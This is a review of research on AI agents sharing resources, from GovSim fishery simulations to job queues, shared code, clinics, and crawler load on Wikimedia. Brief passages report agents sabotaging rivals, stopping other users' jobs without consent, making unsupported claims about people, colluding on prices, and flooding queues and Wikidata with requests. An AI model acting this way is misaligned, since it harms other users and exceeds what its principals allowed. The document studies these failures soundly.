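The improvement in the plentiful fishery could be due to chance, although it looks large. If laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 21% of the time, after correction for six comparisons.

The scarce fishery can feed exactly four agents, so the group must send someone away, let someone starve or live partly on savings. Proposals to immediately exile a named agent made up 16.9% of all proposals, but agents passed only 1.6% of them, compared with 35.4% of proposals to limit catches.

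Letting the models reason at greater length before proposing laws and voting raised success in the scarce fishery to 27.5%, and all eleven successful groups survived by removing members. Starting the group with 100 units in a shared treasury instead also raised success to 27.5%, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, since they could redistribute the treasury rather than exile anyone.

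When one agent could pass laws without a vote, every exile law took effect, but success rose to only 15%. Exile seemed to work best early. All seven runs with a first removal at the very start succeeded, compared with one of the six where it came in the second half. But groups that could agree on a removal so early may have been more likely to survive anyway.

### Worlds with hidden rules

In all of these fisheries, the agents know how the resource grows. Guo and colleagues withheld this information in OpenHarvest, the companion to the harder version of Clean Up described earlier. OpenHarvest is a version of Commons Harvest with apples of five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, hidden rules determine which stage is worth most and which grows back fastest after being eaten. There are more than 60 million possible sets of rules. The most valuable stage may be the slowest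 to grow back, so an agent that learns only which apples are valuable may do more damage.

The agents again kept notes from one trial to the next but could not talk to each other. Every team eventually ate all the apples, including teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which are much newer than the models in the original GovSim tests. These two models did clearly better than a simple program that ate every apple as soon as it could, while the other six did only slightly better.

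In the mixed team, the one cooperative agent kept the river usable in Clean Up because it could do the other agents' share of the cleaning. It could not save the apples in OpenHarvest, because the other agents could still eat any it left on the tree.

### Will more capable models solve the dilemma?

Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures in GovSim to agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of what they took. If they are right, the problem may disappear as models improve:

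1. Groups of agents ruin shared resources because the agents have poor foresight.
2. More capable models have good foresight.
3. Agents with good foresight preserve what they share.
4. So groups of more capable models will preserve shared resources.

The evidence that poor foresight is to blame comes mainly from four reasoning tests that Piatti and colleagues gave to the same models. Scores on each test accounted for 69% to 92% of the differences in how long the models' groups survived. When models chose a catch without group discussion, they chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. But models that reason better usually also negotiate and follow instructions better, so we can't tell from the correlation which ability matters.

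Curvo and colleagues found a stronger reason for doubt. They rewrote the fishery as a shared house where rubbish piles up and housemates must remove it, with the same mathematics. Of the eleven models they tested on both versions, only three always preserved the lake, but eight always kept the house liveable. Agents also discussed taking turns to remove rubbish, but never discussed taking turns to fish. A model that simply couldn't do the arithmetic should have failed in both versions. Perhaps the models tend to choose large numbers, which would deplete the lake but help clean the house.

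The premise that better models have better foresight is easier to accept. van Erven and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning did better in GovSim than general-purpose models of similar size. Borah asked six models to choose between taking the maximum now and following a sustainable plan that would earn more over several rounds, and each model chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time.

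However, models with foresight do not always use it. GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in Borah's test of sustainable choices, yet its groups collapsed in the first round when one agent was king. Borah attributes these collapses to the powerful agent's behaviour, not to poor reasoning. But the kings' actions usually left them worse off, so it may be more accurate to say that the models could reason about the future when asked but often failed to do so when choosing. Similarly, in the energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, more reasoning effort helped only one of three models.

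The weakest premise is that foresight is enough. In the great fish war, every user plans perfectly, yet five users still leave far too few fish. The GovSim arithmetic shows the same problem on a smaller scale, since an agent with perfect foresight will see that it gains 1 ton and loses only 0.4 by taking one extra ton. Foresight can stop agents from destroying a resource by mistake, but it doesn't remove their conflict of interest.

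Recent models seem to recognise that conflict and act on it. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once. Defecting is the correct choice for an agent that cares only about its own payoff, so greater skill would not make such an agent cooperate. In OpenHarvest, the strongest model discussed the dilemma in its notes and still helped to eat the last apples.

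*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models did not help others even when helping was free and their instructions told them to cooperate, and that more capable models sometimes helped less. A very small reward for helping changed this, so the models were able to help but lacked an incentive.

The best evidence for the optimistic view is Borah's game with equal power, in which five of the six models in the table preserved the pool in every run without talking. But the temptation to take more was weak. Agents earned a share of what they left, so taking another dollar raised an agent's payoff that round by only a twelfth of a dollar. There were also few players, and each knew the exact rules.

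Changing the incentives may work better than waiting for better models. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation and found that the most effective were contracts and mediators that choose on the players' behalf. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the partner with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Reasoning ability then favours cooperation, because an agent that understands the contract will cooperate out of self-interest.

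### What these simulations can show

Simulations let researchers change one rule at a time and repeat the same situation many times, which they can't do with a real fishery. But the results may not apply elsewhere, for several reasons.

Models may already know the tragedy of the commons from their training data, since it is a textbook subject. Piatti and colleagues also published GovSim's rules, prompts and code in 2024, so a model trained since then could have learned that 10 tons is the right answer without being able to work it out. Researchers could test this by making the fish triple each month instead of doubling, so that five agents could each take 13.3 tons. Agents that still settled on 10 might be relying on memory.

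OpenHarvest comes closest to such a test, because no model can have memorised its millions of rules. The poor results there suggest that success in familiar fisheries may not carry over. But agents in OpenHarvest, unlike those in GovSim, also have to move around a map and can't talk, so unfamiliar rules may not be the main reason they do worse.

The wording of prompts can also change the results. Shen and colleagues found that three-agent GovSim groups did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons when the prompt described the agents' relations as neutral than when it didn't mention relations, although the two prompts seem to mean the same thing. When Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would exile the voter, approval ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on one added sentence. In another test, a law that immediately removed a named agent won 8% of votes, while the same law with the removal postponed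 until a future crisis won 55%. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference.

Changing the language made less difference. When Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery instructions into Japanese, the two strongest models still preserved the lake for 11 or 12 months, although DeepSeek-V3 caught 28% less than in English.

A survival rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so it is risky to conclude from one prompt that a model is cooperative by nature. Comparisons that keep the wording fixed and change one rule, such as whether agents can talk, are more reliable, though researchers should repeat them with different wordings.

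Finally, most of these groups contain copies of one model. Copies tend to apply the same standard of fairness, so an agent that takes 10 tons is less likely to share the lake with one that takes 20. They may also all make the same mistake, as GPT-4o-mini's groups did when every agent took 20 tons in the first month. A test with identical agents can therefore make cooperation look easier or harder than it would be in a mixed group. The effect of mixing also depends on the models. In tests by Curvo and colleagues, four DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the fish stock all year with one GPT-4o-mini agent among them. Groups of GPT-4-turbo also sustained it on their own, but with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, the stock collapsed in every run, after about four months on average.

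## AI agents that serve different people on shared systems

In GovSim, researchers design the lake and write every agent's instructions. People now also send their own agents into systems that other people use. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, mention computing clusters, code repositories and a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order. Each such system has a state through which users impose costs on one another:

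| System | State | Who changes it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job queue** | Backlog of requests | Everyone who submits jobs | Everyone still waiting |
| **Shared code** | The current version of the program | Whoever gets a change accepted | Those whose own changes no longer fit |
| **Shared budget** | Money or computing time left | Whoever spends first | Those whose work comes later |
| **Website** | Spare server capacity | Readers and automated programs | Other readers, and whoever funds the site |

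### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have run without the excess requests, so we can't tell how much work they prevented.

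A simple model shows why agents might do this. Suppose ten agents compete for each free place, which is worth $1 to any of them, and the system picks one request at random. An agent that sends xᵢ of the X requests gets the place with probability xᵢ/X. If each request costs it c dollars, its expected gain is

xᵢ/X − cxᵢ.

One more request raises the agent's chance of winning a place by about (X − xᵢ)/X², and the agent stops adding requests when this equals the cost c. If all ten agents send the same number, the total is X = 0.9/c. At a hundredth of a cent per request, they send 9,000 requests for every place. Together they spend 90 cents on each $1 place, and each agent wins a tenth of the places, as it would if everyone sent one request. The loss is larger if handling requests uses bandwidth that could have run jobs.

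### Why copies strain a system more than varied users

People waiting for a place would probably check at different times, and some would give up. But agents that run the same model with similar instructions tend to do the same thing, even when they have a huge range of options. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their working copy of some code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on one strategy and defected at the same time.

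This can overload a resource even if no agent uses more of it than a person would. Suppose 100 users each need a server 10% of the time, and the server can handle 20 at once. Average demand is 10, well within capacity. How far demand strays from that average depends on the correlation ρ between any two users, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act together. The standard deviation of demand is

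√(9(1 + 99ρ)).

| Correlation between users | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average demand** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Standard deviation** | 3 | 9.9 | 30 |

Independent users exceed the server's capacity less than 0.1% of the time. Users who always act together all arrive at once 10% of the time, and 80 of them have to wait. The server is idle the rest of the time. If those 80 all wait the same amount of time before trying again, they collide again.

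Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents, because they will have different instructions and come from different companies. It still expects them to act more alike than people do. Mixing models may not be enough to prevent overload. Johnson (2026) found that sophisticated agents running diverse models did worse than simple agents when a shared resource was scarce, though better when it was plentiful. But similarity would help, as in GovSim, if all the agents settled on a modest limit, such as one check a minute.

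### Code that many agents change

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to write an online fantasy game. Each group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the shared code by opening *pull requests*, which the group could then merge. Each merge changed the code for everyone, so the other agents' pending changes had to fit the new version.

The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for the oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, the two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

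Agents running newer models merged most of their changes. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so by mostly keeping to their own files, in effect dividing the code among themselves. Only agents running Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while working heavily on one another's files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

These agents shared a goal, and none of them gained when another's change was wasted, so the low merge rates reflect poor coordination rather than a social dilemma. A high merge rate did not guarantee a good game, since all the games were bad. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, had a similar result. According to a summary on Mintlify, a documentation platform, messages between agents reduced conflicts between their changes but did not raise the share of tests that the code passed. The agents also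 used a fifth of their budget on the messages.

Agents cope better when they don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. In this task, one agent missing a flaw doesn't undermine what another finds. The agents ran Mythos Preview and found 266 flaws. In the parts of the code that separate agents had also searched, the agents with the forum and the separate agents cost about the same per flaw.

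### One agent each, or one for everyone?

In the game-writing experiment, nobody's agent had a rival to serve. Anthropic found that agents with incompatible instructions on a shared system often sabotaged one another, though some models usually ended the conflict with a truce. Paliskara and colleagues studied the milder and probably more common case in which users want different things but could reach a useful compromise. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments:

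- **A computing budget.** Agents for 4 to 16 researchers run jobs overnight on a budget too small for all of them.
- **A merge queue.** Four users each want a fix merged before a release, but there is too little time to test every fix.
- **A clinic.** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent must move a routine patient and find that person another appointment.
- **A group order or booking.** Between 4 and 16 people share a purchase, such as a food order with a spending limit. One of them makes a special request, for example to pay more than an even share so that the others pay less.

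The researchers compared a *coordinator*, one agent that served everyone, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives the share of the best possible value in the budget and merge-queue tests, and the share of urgent cases that the clinic agents fully resolved:

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
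|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Merge queue** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did. The pattern also appeared in models other than Claude. When patients' details arrived over several calls, for example, clinic teams using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol resolved 56.9% of cases, while coordinators using the same model resolved 92.6%.

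Teams sharing the computing budget failed partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a high group score does not rule out harm to particular users.

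In the group orders, agents often paid before reading their messages. When they paid, the special request had been sent to them in at least 94% of completed team runs, but it had entered their working context in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. Agents kept the request 56% to 68% of the time if it had entered their context and 19% to 36% if it had not. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their team runs, though the researchers did not establish that this affected the results.

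More messages would not have solved the clinic's problems. For four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could. Opus 5's teams resolved 81.0% of cases without messaging and 69.5% with it. Agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes, much like the agents that found each other's numbers in a shared memory store. In most cases where Opus 5's teams failed a patient whose details came in over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the facts. Its agents tended to book a later day rather than move a routine appointment.

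A different remedy worked in each place:

| | What helped Claude teams | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | An extra agent to lead the team, told to rank jobs by value | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| **Merge queue** | A lead, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last fix | 97% of the best possible value |
| **Clinic** | Instructions to book a visit that day, act on facts from any caller and finish booking before the call ends | 95.3% of cases resolved for Opus 5, 91.8% for Sonnet 5 |
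| **Group order** | Software that blocks payment until the agent has read its messages | Rescued 73.1% of failed runs for Opus 5, 62.3% for Sonnet 5 |

When the failed group orders were run again unchanged, 45.5% and 30.3% of them succeeded, and letting only a lead agent pay did no better. At the merge queue, agents didn't need a lead once they knew the priorities. The clinic teams overtook coordinators after getting new instructions, but those coordinators had only the original ones, so a coordinator with the new instructions might have improved too.

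A coordinator is useful for comparison but not always a realistic alternative. It has to see everyone's requests and decide between them, and people competing for a budget may not trust one agent to do that.

### Conflicts of interest and failures to coordinate

Some of the losses in these experiments helped nobody. Suppose two jobs each need all of the remaining budget, and each is worth 12 to its user if finished and nothing otherwise. If both agents start, the money runs out and both users get 0. If the agents toss a coin to decide which job runs, each user gets 6 on average. The agent that loses the toss has no reason to ignore the result, because its job still wouldn't finish. The users disagree about whose job should run, but their agents only need a way to choose. Paliskara and colleagues found that spending on unfinished work was closely associated with the low scores of larger teams.

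Other losses come from conflicts of interest. One type of job in the budget experiment had ten parts, each worth less than the one before, from 2.6 for the first to 0.15 for the last. An agent that pays for its user's tenth part gains that user 0.15, but it may use up money that would have paid for another user's first part, worth 2.6. The agent can have a reason to do this even if it reads every message.

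Most of the failures that Paliskara and colleagues describe seem to bring no benefit to the agent that fails. An agent that never acts does nothing for its own user, and an agent gains nothing by missing a message. This is why a simple check for unread messages could help so much.

Ranking jobs by value requires some agents to give up their own user's work. In one scenario, four users together wanted 288 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) from a budget of 100 million, so almost two-thirds of the demand would go unmet however well the agents coordinated. The simulated users stated their needs only once, at the start, but a real researcher whose job came last might tell the agent to ignore the ranking.

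### Crawlers and the websites they copy

Wikipedia is an example of how automated users affect a shared system outside the laboratory. Although its text is a public good, its server capacity is a common-pool resource. AI companies use crawlers, programs that visit and copy pages automatically, to collect text and images for training models. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand for this content has grown significantly since the beginning of 2024, especially for the 144 million files on Wikimedia Commons. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, the bandwidth that people and programs use to download such files rose by 50% from January 2024 to the spring of 2025.

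A visit from a crawler tends to cost a website more than a visit from a person. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of popular pages in caching centres around the world. People mostly want the same pages, so these centres can often serve them cheaply. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which only the main data centres can supply. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots accounted for 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic but only about 35% of page views. If people accounted for the rest, bots caused about 3.4 times as much of this traffic per page view as people did.

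Readers usually don't notice the crawlers, but the crawlers take up capacity that Wikimedia reserves for sudden surges, as heise's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* explains, so a smaller surge can slow the site. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, 2.8 million people read his page, and many also streamed a video of a 1980 debate. Traffic doubled, and some of the site's connections were congested for about an hour, according to TechSpot. Some readers had to wait for pages to load. Readers caused that surge, but the site would have had more room for it with fewer crawlers.

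Agents can cause the same kind of load while carrying out tasks. In October 2026, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent it millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, its database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that this traffic may have contributed to a Wikidata outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out. Donors pay for Wikimedia's servers, and its staff had to work out whose agents were responsible.

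So far this is an externality, since AI companies gain while others pay. It becomes a social dilemma among the companies if sites respond by blocking crawlers, because every company then loses data it could have kept using if they had all crawled more gently. The title of *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) compares this pressure on free online collections to the enclosure of common land.

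Companies can collect the data in ways that burden sites less. The programmer Willison (2025) points out that Wikipedia offers bulk downloads, so companies have little excuse for crawling it. Wikimedia's engineers block crawlers that threaten to disrupt the site, and the foundation has formed a working group to find a more systematic solution, according to its *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*. Some companies have sued over crawling, but Techdirt notes that open-source software projects, many of which also struggle with the load, can't realistically do so.

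### An allocation rule learned from people

An operator that controls access can do more than block it. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a program to share out a common pool among people. The pool held up to 200 units. Each round, a manager offered some of the pool to four players, who each decided how much of their offer to keep and returned the rest. The returned units grew by 40%, so players had to return about 71% of what they received to keep the pool steady. A player gained most in the short run by keeping everything.

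The researchers compared the program with simple rules of the form

offer to a player = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (the player's share of last round's returns),

where R is the size of the pool. If w is 1, everyone gets the same offer, which encourages free-riding. If w is 0, offers are proportional to returns. A player who returns nothing then gets nothing next time, has nothing to return, and is out of the game for good.

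To train the program, Koster and colleagues first built simulated players that imitated people's choices in several hundred earlier games. The program practised on these and then managed the pool for 40 new groups of real people, while 40 other groups played under each simple rule:

| | Equal (w = 1) | Mixed (w = 0.5) | Proportional (w = 0) | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Games that lasted all 40 rounds** | 5% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
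| **Games that lasted with all four players active** | 5% | 30% | 0% | over a third |

Players also earned far more in total under the learned rule than under any other, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule. The program made generous offers to everyone when the pool was nearly full and was stricter when it was low. It cut off players who returned nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a larger offer to draw them back in.

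Koster and colleagues imitated this behaviour with a rule that people could understand. They set w to (R/200)²², which shares all of a full pool equally, but only 32% of a pool of 190 units and 10% of a pool of 180. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned one. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained program, but the earnings were divided less equally. They still preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to follow.

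All the players lived in Britain or the United States and made their own choices instead of delegating them to agents. The manager also decided what each player could have. The owner of a computing cluster has that power, but a website's owner does not have it over crawlers they can't identify. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) covers the case where each participant holds a local pool and exchanges resources with neighbours, instead of sharing a single pool.

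### Agents that leave the key behind

Designers can also change what an agent aims for. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed rewarding a learning agent for what others will be able to achieve in the environment it leaves behind. When the agent finishes, its ordinary reward increases by

γ × α × (the expected future reward of the others),

where γ is the discount factor and α, the *caring coefficient*, says how much the others count.

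In one test, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with a single key. The researchers gave the second agent a fixed rule of behaviour and trained the first with a version of the reward that counts what others receive while both are working. The best behaviour for the first agent depended on α:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
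| **Below 0.011** | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| **0.011 to 1** | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| **Above 1** | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so an agent that gives the other's reward a weight of α relative to its own will return the key whenever α exceeds 1/90. Even an agent that cares very little about others will therefore avoid the most wasteful kinds of harm. Giving the other agent's reward more weight than its own only shifted the burden from one agent to the other. In a related test, very considerate agents took on a lot of extra work to save the next agent a smaller amount.

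Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea only in small grid worlds. An agent on a real system would need a good estimate of what other users want and a way to compare one user's gains with another's. Their first version can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the agent avoids the penalty for harming others until it finishes.

Language-model agents may already show some consideration without such a reward. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that five models often behaved as if they cared about the welfare of other AI agents. But two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more considerate towards their own model family. On a shared system, that could favour people who use the same model. Concern for another agent also does not necessarily extend to the person waiting behind it in the queue.

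### Charging agents for access

A fee on requests would work like the tax on fishing effort. In the queue model, ten agents send 9,000 requests per place when each request costs a hundredth of a cent. If the operator charges a fee that raises the cost to 10 cents, they send only 9. They still spend 90 cents per place in total, but nearly all of it now goes to the operator, who could use it to add capacity.

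An auction would need only one bid from each agent. If the highest bidder gets the place and pays the second-highest bid, each agent does best to bid exactly what the place is worth to its user. Bidding less could lose the place at a price worth paying, and bidding more could mean paying more than it is worth. The operator learns which user values the place most without having to judge anyone's description of their job.

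That argument assumes that willingness to pay reflects need. In the clinic, an auction would favour rich patients over those with more urgent needs. Researchers who share a cluster could instead bid with equal allowances of credits, so they would save them for the jobs they care about most.

Agents might also learn to keep bids low together. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without a direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. If bidders coordinated in these ways, their bids would no longer show whose job was most valuable.

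Neither Anthropic's queue experiment nor *Worse Together* charged agents for access. Koster and colleagues suggest using their training method to design auctions and manage queues, but have tested it only on the shared pool.
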